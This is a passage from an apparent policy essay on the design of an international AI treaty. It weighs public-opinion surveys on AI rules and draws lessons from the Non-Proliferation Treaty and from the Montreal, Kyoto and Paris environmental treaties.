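Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals that differed in their aim (safety or innovation), their authors (governments or technology firms) and their level (national or international). Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 points and international rules over national ones by only about 3 points, though the latter gap was wider for military AI.

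Preferences behind that small average differed by country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg note that public opinion on trade and the environment also follows a country's competitive position. The Chinese and American publics, whose governments would carry the heaviest duties, were therefore the least keen on international rules. They were not hostile to them, since even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale on average. However, respondents in neither country were told what an international rule would require of the other.

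*Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, which found that people trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI, and The National (2025) reported relatively little trust in China among them. A treaty that relies on leading states to report on themselves would therefore be hard to sell to the public in either country, and in many others. Li also found that people who think AI benefits society and who favour cooperation trust a wider range of actors, including the rival.

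Americans who want their country to lead in AI may still accept shared control. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, more than half of those who picked a form of control chose a multinational or public-private partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", so many people had no settled view. The question also measured trust in who runs the systems, not willingness to accept a limit that rivals might escape.

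Polls about falling behind China give some indication of whether Americans would accept unequal burdens, but their results conflict. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 American voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reported that in April 2026 most voters said they would accept stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A Politico poll that September found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters in particular cared about keeping the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

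Opinion may have shifted between those dates, or the wording may explain the difference. "Careful" is easy to agree with, while "fall behind" mentions a disadvantage. All three polls presented a tradeoff between American restraint and American leadership, which is the worst case for a leading state because its rival gives up nothing.

A deal that binds both sides looks much more popular. In May 2026 Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and asked whether they would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China (*National Tracking Poll #2605066*, 2026). The poll found 77% in favour, 47% of them strongly, and 9% against. Trump's name probably raised support among his own party's voters, and someone who backs a negotiation may dislike the treaty that results.

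Republican opinion counts for more than a national majority because an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which in practice means support from both parties. China's leaders face no such vote. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than others did. The officials and executives who would negotiate an AI treaty probably resemble this group more than the average voter does, so they may agree to less than the public's support for safety suggests.

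## The nuclear bargain and the Article VI grievance

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows how governments have reacted to unequal terms in a real treaty, rather than the made-up terms that researchers test in games and surveys. The treaty has been in force since 1970, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts its membership at 191 parties. It is an awkward model for AI because the states with the most dangerous technology, the five that may keep nuclear weapons, face the lighter limits. The other members have complained about this for decades, and the harm their complaint has done is a rough guide to the harm an AI treaty built the same way could face.

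### What each side promised

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China, whose first test was in 1964. States that first tested later, such as India in 1974, can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons. Amending the treaty takes a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five has a veto.

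| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states build them | Immediate | No one |
| II | All other parties | Not to make, receive or seek help with nuclear weapons | Immediate | Inspectors, under Article III |
| III | All other parties | To accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material | Agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
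| IV | All parties | To facilitate trade and exchange in peaceful nuclear technology | None | No one |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | "At an early date" for the arms race, none for disarmament | No one |

Most of the later trouble comes from the last two columns. A small state that joins today must open talks with the inspectors by the day it deposits its accession documents, while the five have had since 1970 to start negotiating and have no deadline for finishing. No state can carry out its Article VI duty alone, either. If the United States wants to negotiate and China does not, each can blame the other, and no inspector or court decides who is right.

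In return for forgoing weapons, non-nuclear states also got Article IV, which confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with special regard for developing areas. This commitment has a flaw that a similar one for AI would share, which is that civilian technology can also have military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and because the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, a state can come close to a weapon and still call its programme peaceful. In Article V the parties also promised that non-nuclear states would get the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply, without paying for the research. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours, but they gave up on the idea and the promise became worthless.

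Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It also required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

States objected to the treaty's inequality before any of its promises could have been broken. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, according to a list published by the IAEA. The abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina and France, one of the five nuclear-weapon states. France, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, but India never has.

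### Permanence in return for promises

The 25-year conference met in New York in April and May 1995. According to Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear states keep their arsenals forever without having to answer for them. Extending the treaty for fixed periods would have given developing countries regular chances to refuse another extension.

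Opponents of indefinite extension did not have the votes to block it. Canada had tabled a proposal for it on behalf of 103 parties, and eight more then signed on (United Nations, 1995), making 111 sponsors among the treaty's 178 members. But the parties wanted consensus on such an important decision, which gave the minority some leverage. Indonesia and South Africa used it to tie the extension to a package that included a stronger review every five years, a set of principles with a disarmament programme, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Kimball and Rydell judge that the extension could not have passed without a vote if the Middle East had been left out. The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) called the package "politically binding", a weaker status than the treaty's.

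The disarmament programme reproduced in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995) offers a small, unplanned test of whether deadlines work. Of its three items, only the ban on nuclear tests had a date, with negotiations to finish no later than 1996. Talks on ending the production of bomb material were to start immediately and conclude early, and the third item was a "determined pursuit" of smaller arsenals. The test ban opened for signature in September 1996, on time, but there is still no treaty on bomb material. The comparison overstates the effect of deadlines a little, because the test-ban talks were already under way and the Cold War had just ended.

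However, the deadline covered only the negotiations, and the test ban has never entered into force. Eight of the states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, still credits the ban with a large practical effect, because no NPT party has tested since 1998, except for a Chinese test in 2020 that the United States alleges and China denies.

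A year after the extension, the non-nuclear states won a legal argument. In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges split seven to seven on whether using the weapons is generally illegal, and the president's casting vote decided the question. They were unanimous on disarmament, reading Article VI as a duty to bring negotiations to a conclusion as well as to pursue them. But the opinion was advisory, set no deadline and found no state in breach. When the Marshall Islands later tried to enforce the duty against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, the Court dismissed the cases in 2016 without reaching the merits.

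In 2000 the NPT parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps", and the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The document contained no time frame, as Arms Control Today's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* noted at the time. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point plan with 22 actions on disarmament. Both plans remain largely unimplemented, according to CIRGOM, a research centre at Université Laval in Quebec.

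The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, almost entirely because Washington and Moscow cut theirs. They did most of this through treaties with each other, without the other NPT members. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states are now modernising their forces, China is expanding its arsenal fast, and France has announced an increase in its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

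### A better deal for an outsider, and a treaty without a privileged class

Under the 1995 principles, a state also had to accept inspection of everything nuclear on its territory and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons before it could buy nuclear material or equipment under a new supply arrangement. India met neither condition. In 2005 the United States set out to trade with India anyway, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, exempted India from its version of the rule. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection but not its weapons plants.

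India thus got the main benefit of Article IV despite having refused every duty in Articles II and III, while states like Brazil and Egypt had renounced nuclear weapons for the same benefit. In terms of the participation condition, the exemption raised the value of staying out of the treaty. Its defenders fairly argued that India would not disarm whatever the suppliers did, and that some inspections were better than none. But exempting a state because it is too strong to exclude gives other states reason to expect the same treatment if they become strong enough.

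The non-nuclear states responded with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017 and which had 99 parties by the 2026 conference. It removes the double standard by banning the weapons for everyone on the same terms, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Rauf reports that none of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states has sent an observer to its meetings, and France fought hard against neutral references to it in NPT texts. The treaty's equal duties therefore require little of its signatories and do not bind the states whose conduct they are about. An AI treaty that banned frontier training for all would have much the same weakness if only states without frontier developers signed it.

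### Three conferences without agreement

The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. People who think Article VI is destroying the regime often cite these failures, so it matters what prevented agreement at each one.

According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States blocked consensus at the 2015 review conference over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia objected at the 2022 review conference to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The 2026 dispute was over a paragraph on Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement, which ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the drafters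 had removed an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, which spared both sides a public veto. The American delegate said in closing that his government had been ready to accept the final draft. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, a commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as the previous two had.

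The conferences failed most immediately because the United States, Russia and, in 2026, Iran and the United States together blocked agreement. The states that care most about disarmament had been ready to accept much that they disliked, which is evidence against blaming the failures on frustrated non-nuclear states. Ireland, speaking for a coalition that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained afterwards that the non-nuclear states had shown flexibility and the nuclear ones had not.

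The regional disputes are partly connected to the bargain, though. The 2015 dispute was about a still unfulfilled resolution that had helped win the Arab states' consent to making the treaty permanent twenty years earlier. The 2022 and 2026 disputes were partly about nuclear-armed states attacking non-nuclear ones. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) points out that Russia had broken the assurances it gave Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but Iran could still argue that inspection had not protected it.

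The United States, Russia and China disagreed in New York about arms control talks, testing and one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text on Article VI. The first draft had called disarmament urgent and affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final version omitted both passages, along with criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. It did call for "constructive dialogue", which might help future arms control discussions.

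The negotiations weakened even a modest reporting duty for the nuclear states. Earlier drafts would have had them present national reports in open, interactive sessions in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, saw widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters about whether the text passed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that if Iran had not been the breaking point, something else might have been. Most likely, the grievance left almost nobody willing to fight for the agreement but did not itself block it.

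### Whether the grievance changes what states do

The treaty exists to stop states building nuclear weapons, and it has done that well, even if a failed conference is embarrassing. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than analysts in the 1960s feared, and Wan counts no defection since North Korea left in 2003. If resentment over Article VI made states abandon their promises, we would expect to have seen that by now.

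Membership alone does not prove that the treaty caused the restraint, because states that never wanted the bomb are the most likely to sign. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) estimated how inclined each state was to commit itself to treaties, then compared NPT members with non-members after adjusting for that inclination. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But this adjustment can only remove differences that are measured, and a government's private interest in the bomb is hard to measure. American protection is a rival explanation for the restraint of some of the most capable members. NATO governments argue that Germany and others have no nuclear weapons of their own because the United States would defend them with its arsenal.

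The study also tests only whether the treaty works, not whether disarmament would make it work better. Jeffrey Knopf examined the second question in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012). Without running a statistical test, he weighed the evidence for ways disarmament could win support for non-proliferation, such as by honouring a bargain or strengthening a norm, and for reasons it might not, such as that states decide on the basis of their own security. He concluded that disarmament probably helps somewhat with some states and matters much less to others.

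The effect of disarmament on proliferation should be sought among ordinary treaty members, when they are asked to do more than they originally agreed to. Sceptics can point out that India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and North Korea built them in the same period that Washington and Moscow dismantled tens of thousands of warheads after the Cold War. The reply is that those three states had hostile neighbours and were never the ones disarmament was supposed to persuade.

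The best example of this grievance is the dispute over the Additional Protocol, a voluntary 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA devised it after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while under inspection. Brazil and Egypt have refused it, and Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. Brazil also has enrichment technology that it doesn't want inspectors to see, so its objection is self-interested as well as sincere. But more than 140 states have accepted the protocol.

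Resentment over one-sided demands for restraint has made it harder to add new duties to the treaty and to reach agreement at its reviews, but it has not made members cheat or leave in any visible numbers. This evidence supports a narrower claim than that of BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026), an opinion piece from a London think tank, which argues that such demands wear away the treaty's authority. Difficulty in adding duties is tolerable for a nuclear treaty, because the physics of a bomb has not changed since 1968. An AI treaty would need new tests, thresholds and reporting rules every few years, so resentment would damage the ability it most needs, which is to agree on new rules.

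### What an AI version would need instead

Several proposed AI treaties borrow from the NPT. The part most worth changing is the cut-off date in Article IX, which limits nuclear-weapon states to those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. If an AI treaty defined a frontier state as one whose developers had finished a training run above 10^26 operations before 1 January 2027, the list would probably consist of the United States and China, and it would stay the same even after India or France had built something better. A threshold with no cut-off date avoids this.

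The NPT lets five states have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them, which is why other states resent the arrangement. An AI treaty would cause less resentment if crossing its threshold brought inspections, testing and reporting requirements. A training ban that exempted existing models would create a similar privileged group, so the exemption would need an end date, or existing models would at least need the same inspections as new ones.

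A deadline worked once under the NPT, when it was for finishing a text. An AI treaty should set deadlines for acts that have a practical effect, such as admitting inspectors, and choose acts that each leading state can perform alone. A commitment that "the United States and China will negotiate limits on training" would repeat the problem with Article VI, because each government could blame the other if it failed to act. They could not do so if the treaty required each state with a training run above the threshold to admit inspectors within twelve months.

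Lagging states would also need a remedy short of leaving the agreement when leading states break their commitments. Non-nuclear members of the NPT have none, and leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt the five nuclear-weapon states. Suspending the lagging states' own safety duties would be a poor remedy because it would add to the danger. A missed deadline could instead release them from burdens such as fees and licensing rules, or trigger a payment into their inspection fund.

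An AI treaty could most easily improve on the nuclear model in how it verifies the leaders' compliance. The NPT requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear-weapon states accept some voluntarily. Under an AI treaty, inspections would naturally fall on the leaders, because there is little to inspect in a country with no large training runs. The leaders will resist, since inspectors could take trade or military secrets. After seeing how the five nuclear-weapon states treated their own reports in 2026, lagging states would be wise to get the reporting duty into the AI treaty's text rather than leave it to later conferences that work by consensus.

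The leading states would also argue over which of them owes more. At the 2026 conference, a Chinese official accused the United States of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities", as the owner of the largest arsenal, onto others. The American position was that all five nuclear-weapon states share the duty. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so Beijing could make almost the same argument about AI. A threshold per training run would answer that argument better than a formula based on national totals.

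A harder choice is whether to put the leaders' mutual limits in the same treaty as everyone else's duties. The two superpowers negotiated their missile limits outside the NPT, so its other members could never hold them to those limits, but the NPT also survived when New START expired. A single AI treaty would give lagging states a real claim on the leaders' restraint, but a breakdown between Washington and Beijing could bring down the whole treaty. Separate agreements could be linked in writing, so that the lagging states' heavier duties start only once the leaders' agreement is in force. This would give lagging states some of that claim and their own treaty some protection from a breakdown.

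The Indian exemption suggests that an AI treaty should plan in advance for states that refuse to join and later build frontier systems. India could not join the NPT without disarming, so the nuclear suppliers had to either exclude it or break their own rule. An AI treaty should let these states join on the same terms as the existing leaders, without a special deal. Until they joined, chip exporters would have to apply their export rule even to friendly governments with money to spend. The nuclear suppliers failed to do this with India.

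An AI counterpart to Article IV would be harder to write than the original. Reactor fuel and bomb material are different grades of uranium, but a single AI model may help develop both vaccines and pathogens. Using a model on the leader's servers is like buying reactor fuel from abroad without learning to enrich uranium. Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing suggests that leaders share knowledge mainly with close rivals. A general promise of "the fullest possible exchange" to a hundred lagging states would therefore probably go unimplemented, as Article V has, unless it specified amounts and dates.

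The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the 1968 draft together, and they might well have stayed out of the treaty if Article VI had set a firm deadline. The duties proposed here would be easier for leading states to accept because they demand much less than giving up an arsenal. Lagging states, however, could find an AI version of the 1968 terms harder to accept than the original. Most states lose no income by going without nuclear weapons, but a state that gives up frontier AI may be giving up an industry. Lagging states have also seen that Article VI, which set no deadline, has not brought about nuclear disarmament in half a century.

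## Ozone and climate treaties

Environmental treaties reverse the NPT's arrangement by placing heavier duties on the states that did most of the polluting, while the others owe less, start later or get help. Negotiators have done this in three ways since 1987, with very different results.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has limits | Every party, developing countries later | 37 states and the EU | Every party, at a level it chooses |
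| What decides a state's terms | Being a developing country with low consumption | Its name on a list | Its own judgment of its "national circumstances" |
| Can the terms change? | The delay runs out by itself | Only with that state's written consent | Yes, with each new pledge |
| Who pays for others | Developed countries, into one fund | Developed countries on a shorter list | Developed countries, with no fixed shares |
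| United States | Member | Signed, never ratified | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |

### Montreal: the same duty, later, with the cost covered

The Montreal Protocol phases out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Article 5 of the 1987 text, published by the UN Environment Programme, let a developing country delay the control measures by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Americans then consumed more than a kilogram each. Under the amended text, a country using the delay had to stay within 0.3 kilograms, and no country could newly qualify after 1 January 1999.

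The per-person ceiling was loose for populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have raised its consumption to about 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the United States used, and still kept its ten-year delay in compliance. An AI treaty that gave each state an allowance of training compute per person would have the same flaw.

The delay did not persuade China and India, the two developing countries that mattered most, to join. They stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's ban on trade with outsiders also gave them a reason to join, but it had been in the text since 1987 and had not been enough by itself.

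The Multilateral Fund pays the "incremental cost" of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory from CFCs to another chemical. Its budget was $160 million for 1991–1993 and $510 million for the next three years. It then stayed between $450 million and $573 million until it jumped to $965 million for 2024–2026. The jump overstates the new money because, under UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*, $428.7 million of the total came from the previous period's contributions and other sources, and the parties agreed to pay in $175.2 million a year. In 2025 the fund's executive committee approved 286 projects across 101 countries for $138.2 million, an average of less than half a million dollars each, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025).

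Developing countries have real power over this money because they hold seven of the committee's fourteen seats. If a developing country cannot comply because the promised help has not arrived, it may notify the treaty's secretariat, and other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. The NPT gives its non-nuclear members no similar power or protection.

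Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*, a commentary from the American environmental group NRDC, Kaur calls the protocol's Multilateral Fund a primary reason for the treaty's success. Developed countries ended CFC consumption by 1996 and developing ones by 2010, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

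The parties to the Montreal Protocol have also kept adding duties, which NPT members have found hard to do. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that an HFC phase-down could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Most developing countries had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, while India, the Gulf states and a few others have until 2028.

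The weakest part of the Montreal Protocol's design is graduation, the reclassification of developing countries as they grow richer. China is still classed as a developing country under Article 5, although it has long been the world's largest producer of many of the chemicals the treaty controls. This has done limited damage because Article 5 gives countries a delay with a fixed end date. An exemption without an end date would continue until countries negotiated its removal.

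Ozone was also an easy problem because a handful of firms made the chemicals and substitutes were fairly cheap. Air sampling can reveal violations, whereas it cannot detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

### The climate convention and Kyoto: duties by list

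The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change made "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" one of its principles. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that states should share the burden equitably, taking into account their past and current emissions and what each is able to do. The principle creates no duties of its own, but it guides how courts and governments read the duties in treaties and customary law. The Court declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle because no climate treaty contains it. Past emissions are therefore a reason to expect more from a state, but the Court did not treat them as creating an obligation to pay.

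The convention's drafters turned the principle into two lists. All parties must compile emissions inventories and publish climate programmes. The developed and formerly communist states in Annex I must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, aiming to return to 1990 levels. The richer states among them, listed in Annex II, must pay for technology and share it with developing countries. The lists barely changed afterwards. South Korea joined the OECD, a group of rich economies, in 1996 but never entered Annex I, while Türkiye spent years trying to get off both lists and was removed only from Annex II.

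The distinction became much more consequential in 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 listed states and the EU but none for developing countries. The targets averaged 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing ones in the same compliance period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001.

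A small limit for China and India in the same years would have met the first condition of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which did not require equal cuts. This fits Bechtel and Scheve's finding that voters prefer a rule under which rich countries pay more to one under which only rich countries pay. A ten-year delay like Montreal's would have failed the condition because it would have put developing countries' duties outside the compliance period. It's hard to say how many of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution would have ratified a treaty that met both conditions, since opponents of any climate treaty could also vote for the resolution.

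Their complaint grew stronger over time. By 2006 China had passed the United States in annual emissions, and by 2012 global emissions were 44% above their 1997 level, driven mostly by developing countries, according to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*. About 42% of all emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came after 1990, so a list drawn up in 1992 became increasingly outdated as a record of who was responsible. China could answer that its emissions per person were much lower and that some of its emissions came from making goods for other countries. Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* described a study in which China's emissions were almost a fifth lower when researchers assigned the emissions from traded goods to the countries that used them.

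### Did Kyoto cut emissions or move them?

Economists disagree about whether Kyoto changed anything even in the countries it bound. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) studied 40 countries that produce over 80% of the world's emissions. They measured each country's domestic emissions and its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what the country consumes, wherever the goods were made. They then compared the averages of both measures for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007.

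Countries that expected their emissions to fall may have been quicker to accept a Kyoto target, so simply comparing countries with and without targets could mislead. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both, and the court has no obvious effect on carbon. They estimated that Kyoto cut domestic emissions in committed countries by about 7%. Those countries' carbon footprint, which counts emissions from the goods they consume, did not fall and may have risen. Their net carbon imports rose by about 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. Consumers had switched to goods made elsewhere, which is known as leakage.

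The data end in 2007, the year before the targets began to apply, so any effect came from governments preparing early. Most countries also ratified in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, and Europe and Japan may have bought more Chinese goods for reasons unrelated to Kyoto. Aichele and Felbermayr controlled for WTO membership and got similar results when they dropped China from the sample, but the other countries' footprints still included Chinese exports.

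Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, call estimates of this kind spurious. Emissions in countries with and without targets were already diverging before Kyoto, so a simple before-and-after comparison attributes an older trend to the treaty. For each of 15 Western countries with targets, they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of places without targets whose emissions had previously followed the same path. The best matches came from American states. After Kyoto, no country's emissions showed a significant and lasting drop below its twin's. The method detected the fall in Poland's emissions after the Soviet collapse, so it can find a large effect, though it might miss a cut of a few percent. In the journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), they report "very little evidence"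 of a reduction among the major emitters.

The economist Nada Maamoun also used synthetic controls but reached the opposite conclusion. She told Climate Foresight, in the interview *Yes, it was a success*, that "we would have been worse off without it", but accepted that the targets were not ambitious enough.

Both critical accounts imply that the treaty as a whole did little to reduce emissions, because imports cancelled out the cuts, according to Aichele and Felbermayr, or because there was little to cancel out, according to Almer and Winkler. Compliance doesn't settle whether the treaty worked either. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) puts the joint target of the 36 countries that stayed in at a 4% cut. They met it as a group, but largely because industry in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed in the 1990s.

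States with targets under the Kyoto Protocol also found it easy to leave. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

### Paris: each state sets its own pledge

The Paris Agreement dropped the list of states with binding emissions targets. Every party must submit a pledge, renew it every five years, and make each pledge more demanding than the last. Each state sets its own pledge, which should reflect its "highest possible ambition". Developed countries still owe developing ones money, technology and training.

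Participation rose immediately, and almost every country joined, including China and India. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted their latest pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. But about 95% of countries had missed the early 2025 deadline, according to Carbon Trust's *Did COP30 pass four key tests on emissions, finance, forests and adaptation?* The 64 plans submitted by that October would cut emissions by only 10% by 2035, roughly a sixth of what the 1.5°C goal requires. UNDP's *Turning Climate Commitments into Action* counted plans from 113 countries a little later and projected a 12% cut.

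The draft decision credits the agreement with real progress, comparing the more than 4°C of warming expected in some projections from before Paris with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their plans. Governments wrote that comparison about themselves, and cheap solar panels and batteries deserve part of the credit. Policies already in place would lead to 2.8°C, according to a UN Environment Programme figure in a story linked from EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Paris got nearly every state to take part and probably lowered expected warming, but it hasn't got states to do what their shared goal requires.

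The International Court of Justice tried to narrow states' discretion over their climate pledges. It held that a pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal and that the state must use its best efforts to carry it out, so filing on time is not enough. However, the opinion is advisory, and no body can reject a weak pledge.

### Who counts as developed, and who still pays

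The Paris Agreement added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the 1992 principle. The Court took them to mean that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It described a spectrum with the most developed states, which emitted heavily and have the means to cut emissions, at one end and the least developed at the other. In between are states that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal.

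The Court did not name China, but the description clearly fits it. Foster, in *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR*, concludes that a state's obligations can grow and that China is the obvious case, because both its emissions and its capacity to cut them are rising. Judge Xue Hanqin, who is Chinese, argued that the idea of a spectrum distorts the basic structure of the climate treaties, which divide states into two groups. For now both descriptions hold. China is further along the Court's spectrum than it was in 1992, but it is still outside the annexes and owes no climate finance under them.

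A legal argument based on current capability has a drawback for poor countries. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) criticises the Court for acknowledging historical responsibility without giving it a practical role. If past emissions hardly count, money for flood defences starts to look like generosity rather than a debt. The article makes this point within a broader critique of colonialism, but it holds without that critique, because donors can cut voluntary aid whenever budgets tighten.

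Governments have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public climate finance for the next few years, compared with about $40 billion a year recently, according to a Carbon Brief analysis in Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026). Only five countries had announced new multi-year pledges, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, so actual spending may fall less. But total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026).

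These cuts came after developed countries agreed in 2024 to aim for $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, up from an earlier goal of $100 billion. They had passed the earlier goal in 2022, two years late, counting money from development banks and private sources as well as their own budgets. Developing countries put their needs at $3.3 trillion by 2035, as King's College London pointed out. When COP31 ended in November 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, blamed rich countries for blocking progress on finance. The group campaigns for more climate finance, but its complaint is consistent with the pledge figures.

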